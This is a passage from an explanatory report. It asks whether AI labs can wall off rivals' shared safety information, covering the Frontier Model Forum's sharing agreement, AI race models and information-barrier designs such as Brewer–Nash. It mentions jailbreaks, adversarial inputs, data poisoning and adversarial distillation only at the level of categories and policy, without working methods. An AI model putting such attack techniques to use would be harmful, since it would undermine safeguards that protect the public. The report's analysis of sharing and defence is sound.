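# Can AI labs keep rivals' safety information away from their product and research teams?

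## What safety information do rival AI labs share?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Others include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (now part of SpaceX), the French firm Mistral and several Chinese companies. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, and they keep much of what they learn about their unreleased models secret. But since March 2025, an agreement has let six of them share confidential information with one another about flaws in their models, attacks on those models, and dangerous things the models can do.

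Rival AI labs share safety information to reduce risk. A trick that gets one lab's model to explain how to grow a pathogen may work on a rival's model too, and the rival will fix the flaw sooner if it has the details. But the rival also learns about a competitor from those details. The lab that discloses them (the source lab) and competition regulators must both consider that the lab that receives them (the recipient lab) may use them commercially. Banks, law firms and consultancies have dealt with versions of this problem for decades, usually with an information barrier, or wall. This is a set of rules, access limits and physical separation meant to stop information in one part of an organisation from reaching another. Leakage is any passage of information to people on the wrong side of the wall, whether intended or not.

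An AI lab would have to put the information barrier between its safety teams and its competitive teams. Safety teams test models for dangerous behaviour, build the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, and look for misuse after release. Competitive teams decide or carry out the lab's plans for products, prices, release dates and capability research, which aims to make models able to do more. The division is rough, and one person can easily do both kinds of work.

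The information labs share often refers to jailbreaks and dangerous-capability evaluations. A jailbreak is a repeatable technique for getting a model to do or reveal what its safeguards should block. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause large-scale harm. CyBench, for instance, measures whether an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws on its own. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), a statement to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, notes that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every CyBench task. Anthropic published that result, but labs also run this kind of test on unreleased models, and a rival would not normally see those scores.

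Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Meserole explained that the student picks up the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. The labs call it adversarial distillation when an outsider does this to their models at industrial scale and in violation of their terms of service.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Most of the known sharing goes through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six are still its only members. According to the FMF's *Membership* page, a firm that wants to join must give evidence that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and the FMF also looks for a proven commitment to safety.

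On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of preparation with the members' experts and lawyers, and some modest trial runs. In these, the Forum briefed researchers at the other firms on material that a member was publishing anyway, including several jailbreaks from Anthropic and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. The agreement goes further, since it covers information that nobody has published. Its declared purpose is to manage risks to national security and public safety, above all from advanced cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Such information, safety intelligence for short, has to fall into one of three categories:

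- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, meaning anything that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended working. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (text or images that somebody has crafted to make a model misbehave) and data poisoning (planting corrupt examples in the material from which a model learns).
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A lab might report who is behind an attack, what route the attacker took, or the technical traces by which another lab could recognise the same attacker.
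- Capabilities of concern, meaning things a frontier model can do that could harm society on a large scale. The examples here are help with CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

A competitor would learn very different things from each of these categories. Reports in the first category contain vulnerability information, meaning ways a model or its safeguards can fail. Threat reports are mostly about third parties. The last category is capability information, which can include what a lab's best model can do before the public has heard of that model. Autonomy is an awkward item on the list because a model that works for hours without supervision is both a safety concern and something customers pay for.

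The voluntary agreement enables members to share information, but nothing in the Forum's public descriptions requires them to. This sharing is separate from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a government authority that something has gone wrong, often because a law requires it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief from May 2026, argues that the two must stay separate because firms will tell one another less if what they share in confidence can become a reportable event.

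Much of the industry is outside the Forum. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine developers on their safety practices, and only four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) are members. The members' overall grades range from C+ to D+, while the other five (xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai) all got D- or lower. So the labs with the weakest safety records, at least by this index, also get no warnings through the Forum. Nvidia, which makes most of the industry's chips and also develops models, is not a member either.

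The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 is the fullest public account of what rival labs have shared, though it is short. It reports that member firms "have successfully shared the covered information", including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop joint resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. These resources include documents on how models should answer such requests and datasets for testing whether they answer that way.

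The update contains no figures, so an outsider cannot tell how much the six firms have exchanged, or whether one of them shares far more than the others. It is also unclear how much capability information they have exchanged. The Forum's general statement covers all three categories, but the specific examples are nearly all about vulnerabilities and defences. A cautious reading is that the labs certainly share jailbreaks and may or may not share unreleased capability results.

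The same update announces a pilot to extend sharing to companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. This would narrow the gap in coverage, but each lab that shares information would have to trust more recipients.

### Exchanges since the progress report

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. The Forum had published an issue brief on the subject in February.

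There is a safety case for sharing information about distillation. Meserole argued before Congress that hostile states can use distilled models for cyberattacks, and that once somebody releases such a model openly, no safeguards prevent its misuse. But the three companies are just as plainly defending their commercial lead against cheaper imitators. Distillation probably fits the Forum's "threats" category, though no public document confirms this. Either way, the episode shows that safety intelligence can be very close to business intelligence. Labs detect distillation by looking for suspicious patterns in how customers use their models, and a sales team would also want to know how customers behave.

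By September 2026 the same three labs were also talking directly. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they had held discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed at a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that Lehane said they needed no antitrust waiver to do so.

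The talks have since produced a plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Under the proposal, the authority would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors, according to 李's Chinese-language summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments.

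The Forum's agreement defines categories of information and limits the purposes for which a recipient may use what it learns. None of the reporting on the September talks describes equivalent rules. Perhaps they haven't been necessary yet, because labs can work on standards from general principles without revealing secrets. But discussions of what counts as a dangerous result quickly become concrete, and participants who know their own labs' results could reveal them.

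In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an Nvidia-backed group, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange that would be separate from the Frontier Model Forum (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). In November the Forum released the first version of a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could enable cyberattacks. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) compares the scale to CVSS, the standard severity score for ordinary software flaws. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* lists four things to score: how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily somebody could discover it. Comments are open until 21 December 2026. All six members except Meta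 supplied a statement of support for the launch.

A common scale makes warnings easier to compare. It may also make them more revealing, because a score for the capability that a jailbreak unlocks partly shows what the underlying model can do.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House on their internal controls (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Forum, did not sign. In early December the signatories accepted deadlines. Each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of these published commitments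 covers information that a lab has received from a rival.

### What is not public

The Frontier Model Forum's index of its work on information sharing, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists an announcement, a progress update and an issue brief, but not the agreement itself. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* noted that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear, and the two documents the Forum has added since then clarify only some of them. The Forum writes that its legal and technical infrastructure keeps the exchange secure and confidential, protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with antitrust law. This claim covers the exchange between labs and leaves open what happens to the information after a lab receives it.

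The three documents contain almost nothing on that point. The Frontier Model Forum says that the exchange brings together the teams who work directly on technical solutions to the risks. It does not say whether those people also work on products or capability research, where they store what they receive, or who else can open the files. The documents also don't cover whether executives who set release dates see the material, whether the lab records access, what happens when a recipient changes jobs, or what a member could do about a breach. The labs may have good answers that they keep private. Companies often have sound reasons to keep security procedures confidential, so these gaps are not evidence of carelessness. For now, though, the case for trusting the recipients rests on their word.

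### Three tests of a credible wall

A barrier inside a lab that receives a rival's safety information would be credible only if it stopped leaks to product and research teams, could be checked, and had the rival's trust.

Rivals' safety information can leak to a lab's product and research teams through a document, a conversation or somebody's memory, and the lab itself may not know whether it has. For example, a researcher who has read a rival's evaluation results and later argues for one project over another might be unable to say how much the results influenced that argument.

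Openness to checking means that someone other than the recipient lab can find out whether the lab keeps the information from its product and research teams. The recipient has an incentive to say that it does, and the source lab cannot inspect a competitor's offices. Regulators are in much the same position unless they have inspection powers or an auditor whose findings they trust.

Because sharing is voluntary, it depends on whether the source lab trusts the information barrier, as well as whether the barrier works. A lab that doubted a sound barrier would still send less information, or send it later, which would reduce the safety benefit. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the value of information sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear competitive disadvantage. A source lab might also trust a barrier that leaks, particularly if leaks leave few traces. Labs would then share freely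 while gradually learning one another's plans, which would concern regulators even if no lab complained.

The Forum's members have kept sharing for more than a year, which is weak evidence that they trust one another to handle the material properly. A lab that distrusted its rivals would have little to lose by staying in the agreement and sending only jailbreaks it had already fixed, and outsiders could not distinguish this from full cooperation.

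## Which shared facts would help a competitor?

A lab that hid everything it received from its own product teams would waste some of the most useful warnings, because the engineers who could block a new jailbreak may well work on the product. How strict a wall needs to be depends on what a competitive team could do with each item, and on whether anyone would have reason to object if it did. The Frontier Model Forum's three categories sort information by the kind of danger. Sorting it by commercial use cuts across them:

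| Shared item | What a competitive team could do with it | Would wider use make models safer? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's account details | Very little | Yes, if security staff use them to block the attacker |
| A jailbreak | Repair its own model, or run down the rival's | Yes |
| A safeguard design | Copy it and get a better product | Yes |
| A dangerous-capability result | Infer how good an unreleased model is, and change research or release plans | Partly, for the people who prepare defences |
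| The training method behind that result | Reproduce the capability | Rarely |
| An expected release date | Time its own launch, prices and announcements | Rarely |

A sales team gains almost nothing from account details such as an attacker's payment card or network address, though a large batch of such reports might start to reveal the source lab's customers. Jailbreaks have some commercial value. A salesperson could tell a bank that a known trick works on a competitor's model, and researchers could use the trick to see how that model behaves without its safeguards. But engineers would mainly use it to fix their own models, as the source lab intended.

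Safeguard designs are worth more to a competitor, but the case for sharing them is also stronger. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that labs which exchange evaluation metrics and alignment methods (ways of getting a model to do what its developers intend) will adopt effective techniques sooner and raise the minimum standard of safety across the industry. A shared safeguard may also help the recipient's product refuse fewer harmless requests. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, call such side benefits "capability externalities". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly and improved performance as well as safety. A source lab might resent helping a competitor in this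 way, but a safeguard can't protect anyone if it never leaves the recipient's safety team. For jailbreaks and safeguards, a limit on what the recipient may use the information for (a purpose limit) therefore matters more than a rule about who may see it.

Training methods are among the facts that would help a competitor most. If a lab found that a certain kind of practice on long computer tasks had made its model skilled at hacking, a rival could use the same method and would probably get a better programming assistant too. The safety case for sharing the method is narrow. Another lab might want to avoid it or check whether it is already using it, but a few safety researchers could do that. Release dates would also help a competitor. Defenders need to know when a model that finds software flaws will reach the public, but they can prepare without telling the people who set a rival's prices.

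### Learning that something is possible

The last item, the dangerous-capability result, is the hardest to classify because it can help a rival even when it contains no technical detail.

Learning that a rival's project succeeded can help a lab decide what to work on, even if it learns nothing about the method. Suppose a project would cost $10 million and be worth $50 million if it worked, and a lab's researchers give it a one in ten chance. The expected return is $5 million, so the lab doesn't pursue it. Then the lab hears that a rival has succeeded, and its researchers raise their estimate to one in two. The expected return is now $25 million, so the lab goes ahead.

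OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's researchers heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that somebody had resolved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics with a million-dollar prize for each. They set a new internal model to work on all the problems that were still open. About 88 hours after the first AI agents started, the system had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the attempt, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

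OpenAI spent millions of dollars because of a rumour that was partly wrong, but the effort still succeeded. The rumour concerned Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity but had not solved Navier–Stokes.

The rumour can't be credited with the whole result. OpenAI had begun training the new model four days earlier, had seen a jump in its performance, and might have tried it on famous problems anyway. Buckmaster and OpenAI also disagree about how much OpenAI knew. Buckmaster alleges, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI already had a team on the problem, and that after hearing of the pair's work it concentrated on "forcing", the part of the problem that allows an outside force to act on the fluid. OpenAI says it gave the different official versions of the problem to separate groups of agents,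 and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. If Buckmaster is right, the episode is evidence that a hint about direction helps a competitor. Such a hint is more useful than knowing that a result exists, and just as easy to pass on in conversation.

A safety warning can lead a rival to speed up its research. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that can prove it has found a dangerous capability and a rival that then decides whether to speed up. The warning proves only that the hazard exists. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the labs that find such a hazard have also reached an advanced stage, against 10% of the labs that find none. Speeding up gives the rival a payoff of 10 if the other lab is advanced and 0 if it isn't, minus 3, or minus 6 once the rival knows the hazard is real. Before any warning, the rival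 would lose 1.4 on average by speeding up. After a warning from a randomly chosen lab with a hazard, it would gain 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1 on average, so it speeds up despite learning that the technology is more dangerous than it thought.

Labs choose whether to warn, however, and the advanced ones stay silent more often because they have the most to lose if a rival tries to catch up. The rival takes this into account and doesn't always respond to a warning. In one version of the example, it speeds up after 61% of public warnings. That figure falls to 8% when Ding adds a confidential channel that reaches defenders but not the rival. In the Forum's exchange, the defenders are the rivals' own safety teams, so it would be that kind of channel only if each recipient effectively kept the information from its product and research teams.

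Ding also has a result in favour of sharing. If a lab's only gain from warning others is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, then voluntary warnings reduce the total risk, even counting the rivals that speed up. This is because a lab would keep quiet if it expected the speed-up to do more harm than the warning did good. Subsidies or good publicity for reporting can undo this result by encouraging labs to give warnings that raise the total risk.

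It is unclear how often real labs behave this way. In April 2026, Anthropic published benchmark summaries along with its warning about what its Mythos model could do to widely used software. Ding concedes that the public record cannot show whether OpenAI changed its release schedule in response.

### How far ahead insiders can see

The most direct attempt to put a number on the value of inside information is *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a May 2026 post by Buck and Anders from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Buck, an outside researcher, gives a median guess that the access that comes with a job at a frontier lab would be as useful as learning everything 2.5 months earlier than Buck otherwise would. Lab employees Buck asked gave a similar median, but nobody has run a proper survey.

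The examples behind the estimate vary widely. OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem at length before answering. A forerunner existed by November 2023 and OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, so insiders had about ten months' notice of one of the field's larger advances. OpenAI also finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release. By contrast, people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data, when Google DeepMind published them, so a confidential briefing on them would have told those two rivals nothing new.

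A lab's failures can also be useful to a competitor. Buck and Anders believe that OpenAI staff learned well before others that more reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. A competitor who knew this could have skipped an expensive experiment. An auditor would have found it very hard to detect that use of the information, because a project that a lab never starts leaves little evidence.

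The 2.5-month gap has to be used carefully in an argument about competition, because Buck was asking what would help make AI safe, not what would help a lab make money. For safety, Buck and Anders rank knowledge of safety and misuse-prevention methods highest, then model capabilities, then algorithms. A head of product would probably put safety methods last. Buck is also unusually well connected and hears a good deal of gossip, so the gap would be wider for an ordinary outsider.

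For a rival lab, the gap could be smaller or larger. One commenter on the Redwood post had the impression that far more secrets pass between labs than from labs to the public. If so, rivals already know much of what a wall is supposed to keep from them. But the commenter also pointed out that people inside a lab work on a promising idea for years before anyone knows it will succeed, and learning about such an idea early could be worth much more than 2.5 months.

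An average is a poor guide to how strong a wall should be. Most shared items would give a competitor a few weeks at best, but a source lab will worry about the rare item that would give a competitor ten months.

Buck and Anders think the gap has been shrinking, because competition pushes labs to release models soon after they finish testing them. Even with Mythos, which Anthropic was withholding from general release, the evaluation results came out about a month after staff began using the model. They expect the gap to grow if one lab pulls clearly ahead, since that lab could then keep its best models to itself. Two months of foresight would also help a competitor more if AI systems were speeding up the research.

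### What is a 15-day lead worth?

Suppose a source lab plans to publish a result in 60 days and tells a rival about it after 45. The rival gains 15 days over everyone who has to wait for publication, and the source lab's lead over that rival shrinks from 60 days to 45. For a project that takes a year, 15 days is about 4% of the time and will usually make no difference.

A shared fact helps a competitor more when the competitor can act on it quickly. OpenAI needed about 105 hours, a little over four days, to find its Navier–Stokes proof and check it by computer. It could have done that three times in 15 days. Mathematics allows unusually fast work because a proof needs no new hardware or customers, and few labs have a model like the one OpenAI used. But changing a price, bringing forward an announcement or moving a few researchers to another project also takes only days.

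Timing also affects how useful a shared fact is to a competitor. A lab that reviews its research plan once a quarter has roughly a one-in-six chance of doing so within a given 15-day window, compared with two in three for a 60-day window. By shortening the window from 60 days to 15, the delay removes most of the opportunities to use the information.

When a decision does fall in the window, the advantage can be much larger than 15 days. For example, the recipient might have to choose on day 50 which project will occupy its largest computing cluster for the next three months. The rival's result would show it which project is better. Without that result, it may pick the worse one and discover the mistake on day 60, when it has to either throw away ten days of work or spend eighty more days on an inferior plan.

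The arithmetic also depends on the source lab publishing on time. If publication slips from day 60 to day 120, the recipient's advantage grows from 15 days to 75, Redwood's full 2.5 months. The recipient might not know the new date, and the source lab would reveal another commercially useful fact by announcing it.

None of this is a reason to delay sharing jailbreaks. A rival's model would stay exposed for those 45 days, and the delay would protect only a small commercial secret.

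### When knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous

So far the worry has been that one lab gains at another's expense. Keeping rivals' safety information from product and research teams might also matter to people who don't care which lab wins, if labs take more risks once they know how they compare.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as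 bad as a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can gain a lot by lowering its safety level when μ is low.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three levels of knowledge. The teams may know nobody's capability, not even their own; each may know only its own; or all may know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Weight of skill (μ) | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
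|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. But labs constantly test their own models, so they are not completely ignorant, and the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. With two teams at an enmity of 0.5, knowing the rival's capability reduces the danger when μ is below about 1.7 and increases it when μ is higher. At full enmity, knowing the rival's capability never reduces the danger.

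When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster, while a leader that is a full point ahead takes no risk. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the ones that take risks. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which quickly becomes unlikely as μ grows.

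In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model of two states, a state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead, at a rate called decisiveness (*m*). A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins about 62% of the time at *m* = 1 and about 95% of the time at *m* = 6. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the older one.

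Whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on how much luck affects the race. For the enmity (0.9) and spread of capabilities that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6, and safer at lower values, where luck matters more. If chance will largely decide the race, a leader with a close rival gains little by cutting corners, so both sides put more effort into safety.

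They illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. With long-range missiles, secrecy sped up the race. The Soviet Union boasted about an arsenal it didn't have, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

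AI labs are hard to place on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is the next version of an existing one, which describes most new AI models. But both papers assume a race with a single winner, whereas AI labs release one model after another and the lead changes hands. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Those races are closer to the present industry, and everyone in them is less careful.

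Experiments offer a little evidence on how people respond to a rival's progress. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs, choosing in each round between a safe step and a faster, riskier one. Their preregistered predictions about the size of the risk and people's taste for it failed. In exploratory analysis, participants took more risks after their opponent had done so and when they had fallen behind. These findings deserve some caution because they emerged after the main hypotheses failed, and the participants were not executives with a company at stake. Still, they are relevant because a lab may infer from a rival's dangerous-capability result that it has fallen behind.

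There is also an argument for letting rivals see each other's progress quickly, and it has become more pressing since lab leaders began to talk publicly about slowing down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can keep pace with safety research or race ahead of it. If each firm sees the other's progress only after a lag, a firm that races ahead can build a lead before the other responds. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development and the lag is four months, that lead equals two months of full-speed work. The firms hold back regardless of the lag when the risk of disaster is high enough, but at intermediate levels of risk they hold back only if the lag is short.

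This kind of restraint requires the people who decide how fast a lab moves to know roughly what its rivals can do, but an information wall is meant to keep that knowledge from them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the labs to track unreleased models. An evaluator could confirm that a rival was keeping to the agreed pace without sharing its test results or training methods, though executives would still learn something about the rival's progress from the confirmation.

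## How does an information barrier work, and how does information get past it?

Banks have the most developed information barriers, which keep staff who handle clients' secrets away from colleagues who could trade on those secrets. Suppose an AI lab wants to copy this arrangement, and a rival has just warned it that the rival's unreleased model can break into a company's network without human help and that a certain jailbreak makes the model do so on request.

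### The parts of a barrier

Someone at the recipient lab has to decide which parts of the warning are sensitive. *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) defines the information that bank walls protect as anything undisclosed that a reasonable investor would find important. A lab could ask whether a competitor's product manager would find a piece of information important. The network result would go behind the wall under this test, but the jailbreak mostly wouldn't count as sensitive, so it could go straight to the engineers who build the lab's safeguards.

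It then lists the people who may see the result. The list should name individuals, because listing a team gives access to anyone who later joins it. It should also be short. If each reader independently has a 2% chance of letting something slip in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 18% with ten readers and 64% with fifty.

Separation helps enforce the list. Information barriers at banks typically include separate entrances and opaque, soundproof partitions, according to Lee and colleagues. In a lab, more of the work would be keeping files separate. The result has to stay out of shared folders, chat channels and meeting notes, and the people who read it need somewhere private to discuss it.

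A log lists everyone the lab has brought inside the information barrier, with the date and reason. Investigators need it after a suspected leak, and managers need it whenever they move people between projects.

Some barriers also restrict what the whole firm may do. A bank advising on a secret takeover may stop trading the target's shares or publishing research on it. A leak then does less damage because nobody can act on it. A lab could similarly promise not to mention a rival's flaw to customers, but it could hardly promise to stay out of the research area where the rival succeeded, since it is probably already working there.

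Banks also monitor and record the communications of employees behind the wall. This discourages careless messages and preserves evidence, but only on channels the bank controls.

Finally, the lab has to test the barrier. A tester could try to open the result from a product manager's account, or plant a harmless false detail in the file and check whether it appears elsewhere. Lee and colleagues explain that a bank can now be prosecuted for having too weak a barrier, even without evidence that anyone misused information. This makes enforcement easier, because an inspector can examine locks and logs without reconstructing a conversation.

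### The Brewer–Nash model

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned the information barrier, then usually called a "Chinese Wall" in finance, into rules that a computer could enforce. The rules were meant for an analyst who advises several companies and must not use one client's secrets to help its competitor. Access depends on what the person has already read, rather than on comparing the person's clearance with a file's classification, as military computer systems of the time did.

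All files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of companies that compete with each other form a conflict-of-interest class. Write *y* for a file's dataset and *x* for its class. Under the read rule, a person may open file *r* only if, for every file *c* that the person has already read,

*y*(*c*) = *y*(*r*) or *x*(*c*) ≠ *x*(*r*).

A new analyst can open any file. After that, the analyst can open a file only if it comes from a company whose files they have already opened, or from one that doesn't compete with any of those companies. For example, an analyst who has opened a file on one oil company can still open a bank's file, but can never open one on another oil company.

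Now take two labs, A and B, and suppose that B has sent A the warning. A's product plans and B's safety file belong to the same conflict class, because the two labs compete. A also holds test records from a hospital, which belong to a different class. The read rule treats three of A's employees as follows:

| Employee | Has already read | May open A's product plans? | May open B's safety file? | May open the hospital's records? |
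|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new recruit | Nothing | Yes, if not B's file | Yes, if not A's plans | Yes |
| Ravi, in product | A's product plans | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mei, in safety | B's safety file | No | Yes | Yes |

A firm of advisers can follow this rule easily. If one analyst has read the first oil company's file, a colleague can take on the second. But Lab A is one of the competitors, so its own plans are one of the two conflicting datasets. Nobody with access to its product plans, including the chief executive, may read the rival's file. If Lab A presented its plans at a company-wide meeting, no current employee would be allowed to read the file, and the lab would have to hire someone new to do it.

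The lab also has to keep a record of what each person has read. Brewer and Nash give the example of a manager who needs a stand-in for a sick colleague. Without a record of what the stand-in has already seen, the manager cannot tell whether giving that person access would breach the barrier.

They also prove that a firm needs at least as many people as there are datasets in its largest conflict class. If a member of the Frontier Model Forum kept its own plans and a separate file on each of the other five members, it would need at least six people, and none of them could compare warnings from two rivals. A real lab would probably treat the five rivals' files as one dataset. That would still keep the files away from the product plans, but a few readers would know secrets from much of the industry.

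The read rule does not stop one person from passing information to another through a file both can read. Mei could read B's safety file, then add a note about the network result to the hospital's records. Ravi may open those records too, so he could learn the result without opening B's file. The write rule prevents this. It lets a person write to a file only if the read rule permits access to it and the person cannot read any unsanitised file from a different dataset. Once Mei has read B's file, she can add nothing to the hospital's records.

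Sanitised information is disguised so that readers cannot tell which company it concerns, and anyone may read it. A sanitised warning might tell A's engineers to strengthen their defences against automated network attacks, without naming B or giving its test scores. But Brewer and Nash point out that sanitising works only if there is enough data to prevent "backward inference of origin". If A exchanges information with only one rival, the origin is obvious. With five rivals, a random guess would be right one time in five, and an informed guess would be right more often if only one of them has a model good enough at hacking to prompt the warning.

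Applied strictly, the model would make B's warning useless. It puts all files about a company in one dataset, so Mei could not even open A's safeguards to repair them. If A filed its safeguards separately, the write rule would still stop her from changing them. It would also stop her from writing the sanitised version, because she has read the original. Brewer and Nash assume that sanitising is possible but do not explain how to do it. In practice, a lab would need an exception, such as a reviewer with authority to release edited warnings, and keeping the secret would then depend on that reviewer's judgement.

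### Routes past a barrier

Computer rules govern files, but much of what a lab knows is in people's heads. The simplest leak is a conversation, such as Mei telling Ravi over lunch. Lee and colleagues explain that such exchanges are hard to police in banks because they happen in private, participants can plausibly deny them, and the whole group of companies profits. Both sides of the wall also have the same owner, so neither has reason to sue the other. Lab A would be in the same position. Only Lab B would have a reason to complain, and it could not see what happened.

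Some people also sit above the wall, such as executives, lawyers and risk managers, and may see information from both sides. The read rule doesn't allow for them, but firms find it hard to do without them. Whoever decides whether a rival's warning justifies delaying a release must know about both. An executive can pass on a secret without repeating it. For example, an executive who reads the network result on Monday might ask the head of research on Tuesday why A's own model is behind at hacking. The same concern applies to risk managers in banks, and trading records offer some evidence on it.

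Decisions that colleagues can see also reveal information. Suppose A's safety team demands urgent hacking tests in 5% of ordinary weeks, but in 50% of weeks when a rival has sent a serious warning. If such warnings arrive in one week in ten, a product manager who sees the demand should raise their estimate of the probability of a warning from 10% to about 53%, even though nobody has broken a rule. The lab could prevent this inference by running the tests on a fixed schedule, but then some tests would be unnecessary and others would be late. A bank has the same problem when it suddenly stops its analysts from writing about a company, since they may guess that a deal is coming.

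People who change jobs still remember what they learned in the old one. Brewer and Nash's rules would never let Mei move to a post that required A's product plans, because the record of what she has read never expires. Few researchers would volunteer for safety work on those terms. A more practical ban could end when B publishes its result, since the result would no longer be secret. If Mei leaves for a third lab, A's locks and logs no longer apply to her. Her new employer could put a barrier around her alone, which law firms call a screen, but only if it knew she needed one.

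The remaining way information gets past a barrier is through someone who is allowed to know it but uses it without meaning to. This can happen without a conversation, a visible decision or a job change.

### Can people ignore what they know?

Mei might come to believe that an idea from B's file was her own. Most of the relevant experiments concern jurors. Participants read or watch a mock trial, and some learn of evidence that the judge tells them to ignore. If the instruction works perfectly, their verdicts will match those of people who never heard the evidence.

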